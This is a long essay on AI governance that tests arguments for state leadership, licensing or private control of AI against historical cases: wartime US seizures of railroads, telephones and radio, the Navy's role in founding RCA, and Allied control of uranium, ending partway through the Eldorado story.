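Advocates of state leadership, advocates of regulation and critics of state control disagree partly about values, and no historical case can settle how much liberty to give up for safety. But they also disagree on six factual questions about the past.

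1. Trigger: did danger bring the state in, or war? If officials took over a technology because it was dangerous in itself, a sufficiently dangerous AI might lead to a takeover in peacetime, as advocates of state leadership expect. If they acted because a war had started, the peacetime laws on radio and aviation are better guides, and those relied on licensing. Critics would gain from evidence that officials had wanted control all along and used the war as an opportunity.

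2. Duration: did control outlast the emergency, and who ended up with the technology? Control that lasted because the danger lasted would support state leadership. A return to private owners under permanent safety rules would support regulation. Critics predict that officials will hold on to powers they no longer need, or will hand the technology to a favored company that then faces little competition.

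3. Containment: did control keep the technology from rivals? Aschenbrenner's argument about Chinese spies needs cases in which a state kept a secret or a material that private owners would have lost. If security rules for private companies would have done as well, that favors regulation. If rivals succeeded anyway, through espionage or their own research, the public paid the costs of control and got little for them.

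4. Harm: did people come to less harm or more? A good safety record under state management would support state leadership, and a better one under an outside regulator would support regulation. Bomb tests and suppressed research count for the critics. This is the hardest question to answer fairly, because the people whom fallout injured are at least identifiable, while nobody can count the victims of a disaster that control prevented or the beneficiaries of an invention that it stopped.

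5. Sufficiency: did licensing do the safety work without ownership? If flying became much safer while airlines stayed private, ownership was not necessary there, which is good evidence for regulation. Cases in which licensing failed and only a takeover worked would favor state leadership. Critics would need to show that safety would have improved as quickly without licenses, or that the licenses mainly protected established companies.

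6. Transfer: are the cases a fair sample, and is AI like them? A list made up only of takeovers will exaggerate how often states take over, so the technologies that governments left alone matter as well. If most dangerous technologies stayed private without disaster, that favors the critics or the advocates of regulation, depending on whether the owners needed licenses. If states took over most of the very dangerous ones, the prediction of state leadership looks better.

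The case for state control or licensing depends partly on what kind of technology AI most resembles. State leadership looks more practical if AI depends on something scarce that a government can hold, as atomic bombs depended on uranium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) doubted that it does, because governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent and knowledge that advanced AI requires. Companies built 51 notable models in 2023, and governments built two. Licensing looks more promising if AI is more like aircraft, with many private operators that inspectors can identify. If models spread as easily as other software, both a takeover and licensing could fail to contain them.

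Another difference is financial. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that greed and debt drive the AI race in a way they never drove the Manhattan Project, and notes that ending the wartime project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that depends on the AI boom has a reason not to restrain it, whether it owns the AI companies or regulates them.

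*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, concludes that historical analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. Historical cases can show how a particular form of control worked and what it required, but anyone applying them to AI has to check whether those requirements hold.

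## War and emergency as the trigger for takeovers

The US government took over private industries in 1917 and 1918 mostly to keep them running. Officials feared that trains would jam, that telegraph operators would strike, or that a factory would stop making guns. In the large cases, hardly anyone argued that the technology was too dangerous for private owners. The main exception was wireless, which the government seized as soon as it declared war.

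### The railroads

Wilson (1917) signed the proclamation on December 26, and it took effect at noon two days later. His authority came from a clause in the Army's appropriations act of August 1916, which let the president take over transportation systems "in time of war" to move troops and equipment or for other emergency purposes.

In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), his statement on the federal takeover of the railroads, President Wilson blamed the structure of the industry rather than its executives. A committee of railroad executives had been trying to coordinate wartime traffic, but efficient routing moved business from some companies to others, and the committee had no power to compensate the losers. Wilson also wanted to stop the railroads' borrowing from interfering with the government's. He noted that every other great power in the war had already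 taken similar control.

The companies' officers kept running the trains, now under a Director General who was also the Treasury Secretary. In March 1918 the U.S. Congress (1918) approved Wilson's compensation terms and set aside $500 million for the costs of federal control. The government had to return each railroad in about as good repair as it found it, and federal control had to end within 21 months of the formal exchange of peace treaty ratifications. Congress called the law "emergency legislation" and said that nothing in it settled who should own the railroads in future.

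The railroad unions wanted the government to buy the companies after the war and run them through a board representing workers, officials and the public. Congress rejected the plan and passed the Transportation Act of 1920, which ended federal control on March 1, 1920.

### Telegraph and telephone

Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, had wanted public ownership of the telephone network for years. As Janson and Yoo (2013) recount in *The Wires Go to War*, he sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages arguing for it in 1914, without success. In January 1918 Congressman James Aswell introduced a bill for permanent government operation, which died in committee. That summer Aswell sponsored a measure that would last only as long as the war, and the House passed it by 222 votes to 4.

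The two measures are unusually good evidence of how war triggers takeovers, because they had the same sponsor, covered the same industry and both came while the country was at war. The comparison is imperfect, since telegraph operators were threatening to strike by the summer and Wilson had endorsed the second measure. Still, Burleson already wanted control, so the war doesn't seem to have created that wish. He had lacked the votes, and he got them by presenting control as a temporary wartime measure.

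Burleson also argued that government control would keep military secrets from spies. This was the closest anyone came to describing the network as a hazard, but the country had already been at war for more than a year with the telephones in private hands. Even supporters of the measure described it as a precaution. Wilson promised to use the power only in a telegraph strike, then used it six days after signing the resolution. He also took over the undersea cables in November, just before the armistice, and critics accused the administration of wanting permanent control.

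The terms carried little financial risk for the owners. Under the resolution quoted in Wilson's telegraph and telephone proclamation (1918), an owner who disputed the president's compensation figure would receive 75% of it and could sue for more. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, had little reason to sue. According to Janson and Yoo, Burleson agreed to maintain its dividend of $8 a share, pay its taxes and cover its losses. He then raised long-distance rates by 20% and approved higher local rates, but the system still lost money. The government ended up owing AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million.

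Customers disliked the higher rates, and the unions disliked Burleson, who took a hard line against strikes. The government returned the lines on July 31, 1919, a year after taking them.

### Smith & Wesson and other factories

The government took over Smith & Wesson because the company rejected a labor ruling. In August 1918 the National War Labor Board, a federal body that settled disputes in war industries, upheld the workers' right to organize. It ordered the company to rehire, with back pay, anyone it had fired in violation of the ruling, according to *Workers Allowed to Form Unions*, a report held by Utah Digital Newspapers. *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest*, a report from Washington, said the company called the board's approach "fantastic". On September 13 the government put the factory under its Springfield Armory.

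Section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916 let the president seize a plant whose owner refused a government order for arms or would not fill it at a reasonable price. The provision only loosely fits the seizure of this company's factory, because the dispute was about unions. Hanna records that the company got the factory back in early 1919 and received 30% of the compensation it claimed.

Wilson treated workers much the same way, because he wanted production to continue whichever side had interrupted it. In *Woodrow Wilson to the District Lodge No. 55*, he ordered striking machinists back to work after they had rejected an arbitrator's award. If they refused, he would bar them from war work in the area for a year. He told them that he had already used "a drastic remedy with recalcitrant employers" and gave Smith & Wesson as an example.

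Hanna describes three smaller seizures with similar motives. The Federal Enameling and Stamping Company, which made fuses, had told the government it was about to close for lack of money. Liberty Ordnance and the Mosler Safe Company could not or would not supply war materials at a reasonable price. But the government seized German subsidiaries such as Merck because they were foreign-owned.

War explains these takeovers far better than the danger of the technology does. But we can't conclude from them that danger alone would never lead to a takeover, because few people thought a privately owned railroad or telephone exchange threatened the country.

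### The ratchet effect

All three of the main takeovers ended within about 16 months of the armistice. Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, argues that this kind of retreat is usually incomplete. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he describes a ratchet effect, in which government grows during a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. The argument runs roughly as follows:

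1. Before the crisis, government grows at its normal pace.
2. A war or depression begins. The public demands action, and officials take on new powers.
3. Paying for everything through taxes would make the cost obvious and unpopular. Officials therefore rely partly on commands, such as conscription, price controls and seizures, whose costs are harder to see.
4. When the crisis ends, officials give up many of these powers. But some agencies survive, along with laws, court rulings and groups that benefit from them.
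5. People have also become used to a more active government, so they object less in the next crisis, which begins from a higher level of state power.

Higgs focuses more on how many decisions the government can control than on how much it spends. That matters for these cases because a government can return a company to its owners and still keep the legal power to take it again.

The railroads fit his account best. Congress gave them back, but the same law gave their regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, new powers over minimum rates, company finances and mergers (*Esch-Cummings Transportation Act*). It also preserved the president's 1916 power to seize transportation in wartime. Winding up federal control took years, and President Coolidge was still appointing a new Director General of Railroads in December 1925 (*Proclamation, December 14, 1925*).

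Later presidents also used the seizure power. Franklin Roosevelt took the railroads for less than three weeks in the winter of 1943–44 to prevent a strike. Harry Truman seized railroads in 1946, 1948 and 1950. The 1948 seizure, recorded in the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, came almost three years after the fighting had stopped, though the state of war had not formally ended. The power is still in the U.S. Code, under *Control of transportation systems in time of war*.

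The telephone case fits Higgs's ratchet less well. Federal officials stopped running the system and setting its rates, and the state regulators whom Burleson had overridden regained their authority. The more lasting change was to the industry. Burleson had told competing telephone companies to combine wherever practicable, and he approved 34 consolidations. Janson and Yoo argue that he did more than AT&T's president to restore its monopoly. In 1921 Congress made further mergers easier. The takeover strengthened a private monopoly more than it enlarged the government, which is closer to what critics of state control predict.

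Smith & Wesson went back to its owners with little lasting change, but the government used seizure far more widely in the next war. In the three months before Japan's surrender in 1945, it was seizing about one plant a week, according to a government study that Hanna quotes. Its targets now went beyond arms factories and transport. In April 1944, 30 soldiers entered the Chicago headquarters of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company that had defied the labor board, according to the ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952*.

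Roosevelt's 1933 gold order is the best support for Higgs's thesis. During a peacetime banking crisis, he ordered Americans to hand over most of their gold. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 to deal with German property and had amended in the spring of 1933 to cover peacetime emergencies.

The most important objection to the thesis is that nobody can observe how government would have grown without the crisis. Congress had already strengthened railroad regulation in 1906 and 1910, so it might have done so again around 1920 even without the war. An older explanation, from the nineteenth-century German economist Adolph Wagner, is that governments grow as societies become richer and more complex. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest public sectors in the world. Higgs does not claim that crises explain all of the growth,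 but it is unclear how much they do explain.

Governments can also give up control they have gained. Congress deregulated much of the railroad industry in 1980 and abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995. Counting any surviving statute as support for the ratchet theory would also make the theory almost impossible to refute. A power that presidents use repeatedly is much better evidence than one that nobody has used since 1918.

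The evidence from 1917 and 1918 mostly supports Higgs's view of legal authority, but mostly contradicts his view of operation and ownership, which the government gave up. So a company's owners may well get their business back after an emergency, but the government will find it easier to take it again.

### Directing research in wartime

Wartime governments also wanted weapons that did not yet exist, and to develop them they needed scientists more than factories. The United States had little experience of gas warfare when it entered the First World War. The Bureau of Mines, a civilian agency that knew about poisonous gases from its work on mine safety, organized gas research at American University in Washington and at other universities.

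In June 1918 President Wilson transferred poison gas research from the Bureau of Mines to the Army's new Chemical Warfare Service. The bureau's director and many of the civilian chemists objected, but the Army wanted research, manufacture and use in the field under one command. It had already begun building its own gas plants at Edgewood, Maryland, partly because private manufacturers were reluctant to make products that were dangerous to handle and had little peacetime market.

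The Army took the program from another government agency, although this is sometimes described as a military takeover of private science. Danger mattered mainly because it deterred private companies, so there was no thriving poison gas business to seize. After the war, the Army's leaders wanted to abolish the service, but chemists and the chemical industry lobbied for it, and Congress made it permanent in 1920. Its survival fits the fourth step of Higgs's account well.

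In the Second World War, the government directed a much larger research effort while leaving the laboratories in private hands. Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in June 1941, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, to develop weapons and military medicine. The office chose the problems and signed more than 2,000 contracts, worth about half a billion dollars, with the universities and companies that worked on them. The results included major advances in radar, many of them from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a fuse that detonated a shell near its target.

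Irvin Stewart, executive secretary of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, wrote in *Organizing Scientific Research for War* (1948) that the office aimed to leave contractors with neither a profit nor a loss. It paid for the research and a share of each contractor's overheads. Under the usual patent terms, the contractor owned its inventions and the government could use them free of charge. For atomic research and some other subjects, the office used a stricter clause that let the government decide who would own the patents.

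The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) is strong evidence that a government can steer a technology in an emergency without owning it. But the arrangement depended on the war, which made scientists willing to work on the government's problems and keep its secrets. It also had limits. Early research on the atomic bomb went through OSRD, but the Army took over in 1942, when the project needed enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium. OSRD closed in 1947, although many of the universities it had worked with continued to depend on military research money.

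### What a president can still do

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The law lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities, and expand supply through loans and purchases. Truman's officials used these powers to ration raw materials to industry.

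The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The government can still direct some of what a company does without taking it over. It can do so in peacetime, because Congress has extended the Act's definition of national defense to cover natural disasters and terrorism. In March 2020, for example, President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. By Hanna's count, Congress has renewed the Act more than 50 times, so an emergency measure has become a routine part of government. In 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

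The main legal limit on seizure comes from a steel dispute during the Korean War. In early 1952 the steel companies refused to raise wages unless the government let them charge more for steel, and the steelworkers' union prepared to strike. On April 8 President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. He didn't rely on a particular statute. His lawyers argued that the president's general constitutional powers, including his role as commander in chief, were enough.

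The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power must come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure. When Congress rewrote the labor laws in 1947, it had considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

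Black then argued that the president's constitutional power as commander in chief didn't extend to taking private property at home to stop a labor dispute from interrupting production. He also rejected the idea that Truman was carrying out the law, because no law authorized the seizure. Truman had made the policy himself, and making that kind of policy was Congress's job.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has influenced later cases more. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had set other procedures for such disputes.

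In *Youngstown*, the Court objected to Truman acting without Congress, not to seizure itself. In 1919 it had upheld Wilson's takeover of the telephones, which a joint resolution had authorized. Several statutes still allow seizures. One, which appears in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2538* under an older section number, covers manufacturing plants whose owners refuse compulsory government orders, and applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". It descends from section 120 of the 1916 law. A president therefore has fairly clear authority to seize certain plants during a war or shortly before one, but would probably need a new law to take over a company in peacetime merely because its product was dangerous.

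The case also weakens the strongest version of the ratchet argument. By 1952 Americans had lived through dozens of seizures, and Truman may have assumed that one more would be acceptable. But even during a war, the Court reduced what a president could do alone.

### The peacetime exceptions

States also intervene in peacetime. Congress passed the aviation law of 1926 to deal with crashes and the Radio Act of 1927 to deal with interference. Danger, or at least disorder, prompted these laws, as war had prompted the takeover of the railroads, but this time the owners kept their businesses.

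In the United States, war has usually led to seizure, while danger in peacetime has led to licensing. This pattern favors the advocates of regulation, but the gold order of 1933 shows that a severe economic crisis can also lead to compulsory transfers of property. Hanna finds it surprising that the Depression didn't also lead to a wave of company takeovers. Roosevelt's government mostly created new public enterprises instead.

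The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the most difficult exception to the pattern of war triggering takeovers. Congress chose state ownership of fissionable material almost a year after Japan's surrender, and the danger of the bomb clearly influenced its decision. With no war under way, there was no obvious date for ending state control. But the government had run the wartime project itself, so Congress was deciding whether to keep a technology rather than seize one.

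## The US Navy's control of wireless and the founding of RCA

The Navy ran almost all American radio from April 1917 until March 1920. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels tried hard to make this control permanent, but Congress refused. By March 1920, however, naval officers had helped create the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the private company that took over the long-distance stations. Their role makes it harder to say when state control of radio ended.

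### The quarrel before the war

The Navy's dislike of the Marconi companies began in 1899, when American Marconi refused to sell the Navy radio sets and offered to lease them instead. The standard lease barred customers from exchanging messages with anyone who used another maker's equipment, according to *The Navy and the Patent Situation*, a chapter of Howeth's official history (1963). The Navy turned down the offer and bought German sets.

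The other complaint was interference. Early transmitters made radio waves with electric sparks, which spread each signal over many frequencies. *The Continuous Wave* (Aitken, 1985) calls the spark transmitter "inevitably a dirty transmitter", because it disturbed stations on frequencies far from its own. In 1904 a board set up by President Theodore Roosevelt proposed giving the Navy most of the government's radio work and restricting commercial stations. Congress never enacted the plan, but the Navy largely behaved as if it had, according to *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Origin and the Navy* (Merrill).

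The Radio Act of 1912 gave officials little power in peacetime. The Attorney General advised that the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a license to an applicant who met the Act's terms. But in "time of war or public peril or disaster", the president could close any station or hand it to a government department, with just compensation to the owner.

When war broke out in Europe in August 1914, President Wilson banned unneutral radio messages from American soil and told the Navy to enforce the ban. American Marconi disputed the Navy's right to censor it. After the company's station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, handled a message from a British cruiser, the Navy shut the station for three and a half months. The company went to court and lost (White, *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*). The Navy also took over a German-built station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, ten months before it took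 the station at Sayville.

Late in 1916 a committee of government departments drafted a bill that would have let naval stations compete for commercial messages while the Secretary of Commerce set the private companies' rates. Edward Nally, who managed American Marconi, reasonably objected that the government could then undercut rivals whose prices it controlled (Howeth, 1963, *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*). The bill was still in a congressional committee when the United States entered the war.

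A week before that, Navy Secretary Daniels told Congress in a written statement that private stations were "a serious menace to our neutrality" (Daniels, 1917). He wrote that the power to seize them once war broke out was "not sufficient", and asked Congress to buy most of them. Like Burleson with the telephones, Daniels wanted control before the war gave him the legal means, but he also thought private radio was dangerous in itself.

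### The takeover of April 1917

Wilson signed *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) on April 6, the day the United States declared war. It directed the government to take over every station the Navy needed, "to the exclusion of any other control or use", and allowed it to close the rest. Merrill counts 53 commercial stations taken and 28 closed, but a note to Daniels's statement gives the number taken as 59.

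The order printed in QST's *War!* (1917) required amateurs to lower their antennas to the ground and disconnect their equipment, including receivers. A receiver can't interfere with anyone's signal, so the ban on receivers probably had more to do with fear of spies. In Buffalo, police and sheriff's deputies had closed more than 300 amateur stations by mid-April, according to *Shut Down and Called Up*.

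The war also broke a deadlock over patents. The best receivers used the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified weak signals. In September 1916 a court found that Lee de Forest's tube infringed a Marconi patent, and that Marconi had infringed de Forest's. Neither side could make the tube without the other's consent. Manufacturers supplied the Navy anyway, because they believed that patent owners could sue only the government. The manufacturers threatened to stop work after the Supreme Court ruled in March 1918 that they were liable.

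Franklin Roosevelt, then acting Navy Secretary, responded with a letter accepting some of the liability on the government's behalf. In July Congress told patent owners to bring their claims against the United States. Manufacturers could then combine everyone's inventions in one radio set. After the war a government board recommended paying the owners about $2.9 million, on roughly $40 million of equipment. Congress left the claims to the courts, which settled most of them.

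The government freed the manufacturers from lawsuits by promising to pay. Merrill credits nationalization with freeing the industry, but the government could have made that promise without running any stations.

### Buying the stations

The Navy controlled the private stations but didn't own them, and it would have to return them once the emergency ended. In 1918 it began buying them.

The Navy's first large purchase was from Federal Telegraph, a California company whose arc transmitters, unlike spark transmitters, produced a continuous wave on a single frequency. That spring a lawyer for British Marconi told a naval officer that Marconi was about to buy Federal's patents for $1.6 million. On May 15 the Navy bought the patents and Federal's stations for the same amount.

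The Navy's purchase of Federal's patents was a bad bargain. Aitken found that only about $1 million reached Federal's treasury. Another $480,000 went as a commission to a firm that Federal's president secretly controlled. In 1921 the Navy gave the patents back for nothing, keeping only a license to use them. Aitken also doubts that the purchase denied Marconi very much. The basic British patent had expired, and Cyril Elwell, the engineer who had brought the arc to America, was building transmitters in Britain for anyone who would pay him.

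The second purchase was aimed more directly at American Marconi. Commander Stanford Hooper, who ran the Navy's Radio Division, had persuaded the U.S. Shipping Board to let the Navy supply radios for its new merchant ships. The official reason was to stop the two agencies from competing for equipment, but according to Howeth's *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I* (1963), the real reason was to weaken American Marconi and help Daniels toward a monopoly.

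Hooper then pressed the Board to buy the sets that ships were leasing. American Marconi replied that its shore stations would be useless without the ships, and that the government should buy both. The government agreed and paid $1.45 million for 45 coastal stations and 330 ship stations. It completed the deal on November 30, 1918, nineteen days after the Armistice, so the fighting can't have been the reason for the purchase. Congress had not authorized it, and some members later threatened Daniels with impeachment over it.

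The Navy now controlled all American ship and coastal radio. The only important stations still privately owned were American Marconi's high-powered ones, built to reach Europe and Asia, which the company was waiting to get back.

### Daniels asks Congress for a permanent monopoly

Daniels revived his bill to give the Navy "exclusive ownership of all wireless communication for commercial purposes", and hearings opened on December 12, 1918. He described the network the Navy had built during the war, praised its foresight in buying the stations, and asked Congress to let it keep them. He particularly wanted the transoceanic stations, which he regarded as military instruments that would otherwise return to a foreign-controlled company.

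American Marconi led the opposition to the bill, with help from the National Wireless Association. Amateurs had opposed it too, until the Navy's director of communications offered an amendment that satisfied many of them. Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania was angrier about the purchases. He told Daniels that the committee had refused to approve buying the stations, and that Daniels had bought them with government money anyway.

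The committee unanimously tabled the bill on January 16, 1919. Even its Democrats abandoned their own administration's bill, and the newly elected Congress had not yet taken office. The common explanation that the Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both houses is therefore incomplete. Aitken adds that wartime control of the telegraph had left few people in either party fond of government ownership. He thinks Daniels might have won naval control of the coastal stations if he had asked for nothing more.

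Daniels tried again in July, asking for a Navy monopoly of ship-to-shore and transoceanic radio. Congress ignored the request but let naval stations carry commercial messages for two years where private service was inadequate. It extended that permission twice and made it permanent in 1927, a small example of Higgs's ratchet.

### How naval officers helped to create RCA

After the bill failed, most naval officials gave up on public ownership and looked for an American company to support. An alternator developed by Ernst Alexanderson, an engineer at General Electric (GE), soon gave them a reason to hurry. The alternator was a large rotating machine that produced a powerful continuous wave. One was installed at American Marconi's station in New Brunswick, New Jersey, while the Navy was running the station, and it had carried most of the radio traffic to Europe since early 1918.

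In March 1919 British Marconi resumed talks with GE about exclusive use of the alternator. It offered a little over $3 million for 24 machines and, when GE asked for royalties instead, offered another $1 million toward development costs (Howeth, 1963, *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*). Hooper heard about the talks and asked GE to wait.

On April 8 he and Rear Admiral William Bullard, the new director of naval communications, met GE's executives in New York. Bullard argued that the sale would give Britain a near-monopoly of world communications. He wanted a radio version of the Monroe Doctrine, the old American policy of keeping European powers out of the Western Hemisphere. Owen Young, a GE vice-president, answered that the company had spent heavily on the alternator and that the Marconi companies were its only large customers. GE nevertheless broke off the talks with Marconi,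 which left it with a machine that had cost more than $1 million to develop and that nobody else was ready to buy. The solution was for GE to set up its own radio company.

Young later said that Bullard had taken him aside that day and told him, as a state secret, that President Wilson personally wanted the alternator kept from Marconi. How much of this is true is disputed. In 1929, after Wilson and Bullard had both died, Wilson's doctor, Cary Grayson, testified that the president had wanted to send Young a message about protecting American radio. Howeth believes that Bullard had instructions, possibly secret, from the president.

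Aitken is more skeptical. He concludes that Wilson probably did ask Bullard to look after American radio interests, but doubts that Wilson mentioned GE, and this seems the best reading of the evidence. Hooper remembered Bullard arriving in Washington with only a vague message from Paris, which Bullard didn't understand until Hooper told him about the alternators. Bullard's published account doesn't mention Wilson, and neither Wilson's diary nor Grayson's records the episode. Young also had a motive to stress official backing, since the public came to resent RCA as a monopoly.

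GE and the Navy drafted a charter under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly on long-distance radio. When Daniels returned from Europe, he would not sign until he had consulted the Cabinet and Congress, and GE went ahead without him.

GE still had to deal with American Marconi, and the government's position helped. The Navy was running the company's high-powered stations, and Hooper had told Nally bluntly that foreign control had to end. The British directors also feared that Congress might ban foreign-owned stations. In September 1919 they sold GE their controlling shares, for $3.5 million by Merrill's account.

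GE incorporated RCA in Delaware on October 17, 1919. Only American citizens could be directors or officers, and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of the stock. The directors could also invite the government to take part in running the company. They asked Wilson for a naval officer to present the government's views at their meetings, and he approved Bullard, who attended 29 of the 32.

Young became chairman of RCA, and Nally, who had led the fight against Daniels's bill, became president. Most of American Marconi's staff moved to the new company. RCA began carrying messages across the Atlantic on March 1, 1920, when the Navy gave up the high-powered stations.

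### The patent pool and the antitrust case

The wartime protection against patent suits covered only equipment made for the government. After the war, nobody could legally make a modern radio for the public, because GE, the telephone company AT&T, Westinghouse and others each held some of the necessary patents. In a January 1920 letter, the Navy urged GE and AT&T to reach an agreement on vacuum tubes. Many ships now had transmitters whose signals other ships could receive well only with tubes, and the Navy warned that lives were at risk.

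In July the two companies agreed to license their patents to each other. United Fruit, which ran its own radio network in Central America, joined them in 1921, followed by Westinghouse. Together they formed a patent pool, in which each member could use the others' inventions within agreed limits. GE and Westinghouse made radio equipment and RCA sold it. By early 1921 RCA owned or could use more than 2,000 patents.

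RCA then refused to sell tubes to rival radio companies, or to shipowners who didn't lease or buy its equipment or use its maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young that a few people inside RCA were determined to have a monopoly, and Young asked him to be patient. In April 1921 the Navy's engineering bureau warned that the patent agreement might seem to be "furthering a monopoly rather than breaking it". RCA started selling tubes for use on competitors' ship stations in 1922, but on terms that Howeth thinks no competitor could have survived for long.

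That year Americans began buying home receivers in huge numbers, and RCA sued other manufacturers for infringement. Public anger led the House of Representatives to order a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and in 1927 RCA began licensing reputable manufacturers on fairer terms. Howeth, who is otherwise proud of the Navy's part in founding RCA, concludes that the leading companies' patent policy slowed radio's development for more than five years.

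Reason's *How the Government Created RCA* makes a similar criticism from a free-market position, arguing that the patent pool made innovation easier for its members and harder for everyone else. The criticism is fair, but without some agreement the patent deadlock would have continued. The Navy could have pressed for licenses to any competent manufacturer on equal terms, which was roughly what its officers had expected RCA to offer.

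In 1930 the government brought an antitrust case against RCA. A consent decree in 1932 separated the company from GE and Westinghouse, which had to give up their RCA stock.

### Failure of state control, or control by other means?

Daniels failed to secure Navy ownership of American radio, and within sixteen months of the Armistice the Navy was handing back the most valuable stations. Hooper and Bullard, who cared more about removing the British, largely succeeded. About six months after their meeting in New York, American Marconi's business was passing to a company that foreigners could not control, without an act of Congress.

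The officers had little formal authority over GE but considerable leverage over the industry. The Navy was a major customer and operated Marconi's stations. It also owned Federal's patents, and Daniels promised GE that Federal would not build commercial transmitters until he decided on the charter. This leverage gave the Navy fairly effective control over who owned the industry.

The Navy had much less influence over how the owners behaved. Bullard sat in on RCA's board meetings, but the Navy still had to resort to letters of complaint about vacuum tubes. When the Navy Secretary objected to one of RCA's plans in December 1921, Young replied that he didn't know which department had the authority to speak for the government on radio. RCA had needed the Navy's help to get started, but by then it had the stations and the patents, and the Navy had little left to offer it or threaten it with.

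Removing the British may also have mattered less than the officers believed. Aitken argues that American officials overestimated Britain's economic strength after the war, and that the United States already led in long-distance communications technology. Powerful vacuum tubes made the alternator obsolete by the late 1920s.

The case fits the critics' prediction best on duration. The Navy stopped operating private stations soon after the war, but a company it had favored remained dominant until 1932. Supporters of state leadership could reply that Congress got a private monopoly because it had rejected a public one. Daniels said much the same in his last annual report, writing that radio should be either a government or a private monopoly.

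But radio soon turned out not to need a single owner. Americans bought 100,000 home receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, many of them from companies outside the pool. Under Daniels's bill, the Navy would have decided whether commercial broadcasting could begin.

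## The Allied seizure of uranium supplies

Unlike a radio transmitter, which an amateur could build from ordinary parts, an atomic bomb required uranium. During the Second World War the United States, Britain and Canada tried to control as much of the world's uranium as they could. By 1945 they held nearly all the output of the countries then producing it, but the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

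### Why uranium looked easy to control

Before the war, companies mined pitchblende, a uranium ore, mainly for its radium, which doctors used to treat cancer. Uranium was a by-product used mostly as a yellow pigment. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, explains that few people had looked for uranium and most believed it was rare.

The Allies knew of three main sources of uranium: the Belgian Congo, Canada, and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which Germany held during the war (Zeman, *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*). One company, Union Minière, mined the Congo ore, and another, Eldorado, mined the Canadian ore.

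The Allied ore was also unusually rich. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, defines high-grade ore as at least 50% uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2%. A country without rich ore would have to dig and process many times as much rock for each bomb. An agreement with two companies therefore seemed likely to solve most of the problem.

### How Canada took over Eldorado

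Gilbert LaBine found pitchblende at Great Bear Lake, just south of the Arctic Circle, in 1930. His company closed the mine there in 1940, when it had more ore than it could sell. The company also owned the only working uranium refinery in North America, at Port Hope, Ontario, where it held a large stock of uranium oxide left over from making radium.

The US government ordered about eight tons of this oxide in 1941 and 60 tons in March 1942, which was enough to reopen the mine. *Use of Canadian Uranium in the World's First Atomic Bombs* (Edwards, 1998) reproduces long extracts from the official histories, including Robert Bothwell's history of Eldorado. On June 15, 1942, British visitors told the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, about the bomb. They wanted someone friendly to acquire the property, partly to prevent competition from driving up the price. King's advisers recommended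 owning the deposit as well as controlling it, and King authorized the government to buy a majority of the shares. President Roosevelt approved in July.

The secret purchase went ahead that year, but in 1943 Canadian officials could not find out what LaBine had agreed to sell to the US Army. By Bothwell's figures, Eldorado had by then promised the Army 850 tons on top of the first 60. According to The Walrus (2023), the British and Canadian scientists working on a reactor in Montreal could not get enough uranium, and one of them estimated that the Americans had claimed Eldorado's planned output until as late as 1946. The head of Canada's research council complained to General Groves, who ran the American bomb project. Owning shares had evidently given Ottawa little control over sales, and the rival buyer that concerned it most at this point was the United States, its ally.

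In September 1943 the Canadian government took control of all staking and mining of radioactive minerals, according to CIM Magazine's *Radium's first port of call in Canada*. On January 28, 1944, it expropriated Eldorado. Shareholders received $1.35 a share, a little over $5 million in total, and when they complained, officials told them not to ask questions (Time's *Radium City*). They learned the reason in August 1945, after Hiroshima.

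Unlike the government, the shareholders didn't know why uranium was about to become valuable. That makes the price look less generous, even though it was about 18 times the company's 1942 profit and the mine had recently shut for lack of customers.

### Fraud, sales and the limits of ownership

Expropriation changed Eldorado's owner but not its managers. LaBine stayed on as president. Carl French, who ran the company's finances, Marcel Pochon, who ran the refinery, and Boris Pregel, its sales agent in New York, also stayed. Audits had already shown that radioactive material was missing, and investigators later accused the three men of diverting the company's profits and materials to firms they secretly owned.

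In 1945 the government appointed an accountant, J. Grant Glassco, to investigate. It authorized him to search the premises of 45 companies and individuals, by force if necessary, and shielded him from legal liability. Time's *Suspicions* reported that officials also suspected an attempt to form an international uranium cartel with Congo interests. Eldorado sued French and Pregel for about $2.7 million and settled on terms it did not disclose. The government dropped the criminal charges against French and Pochon, arguing that a trial would reveal military secrets.

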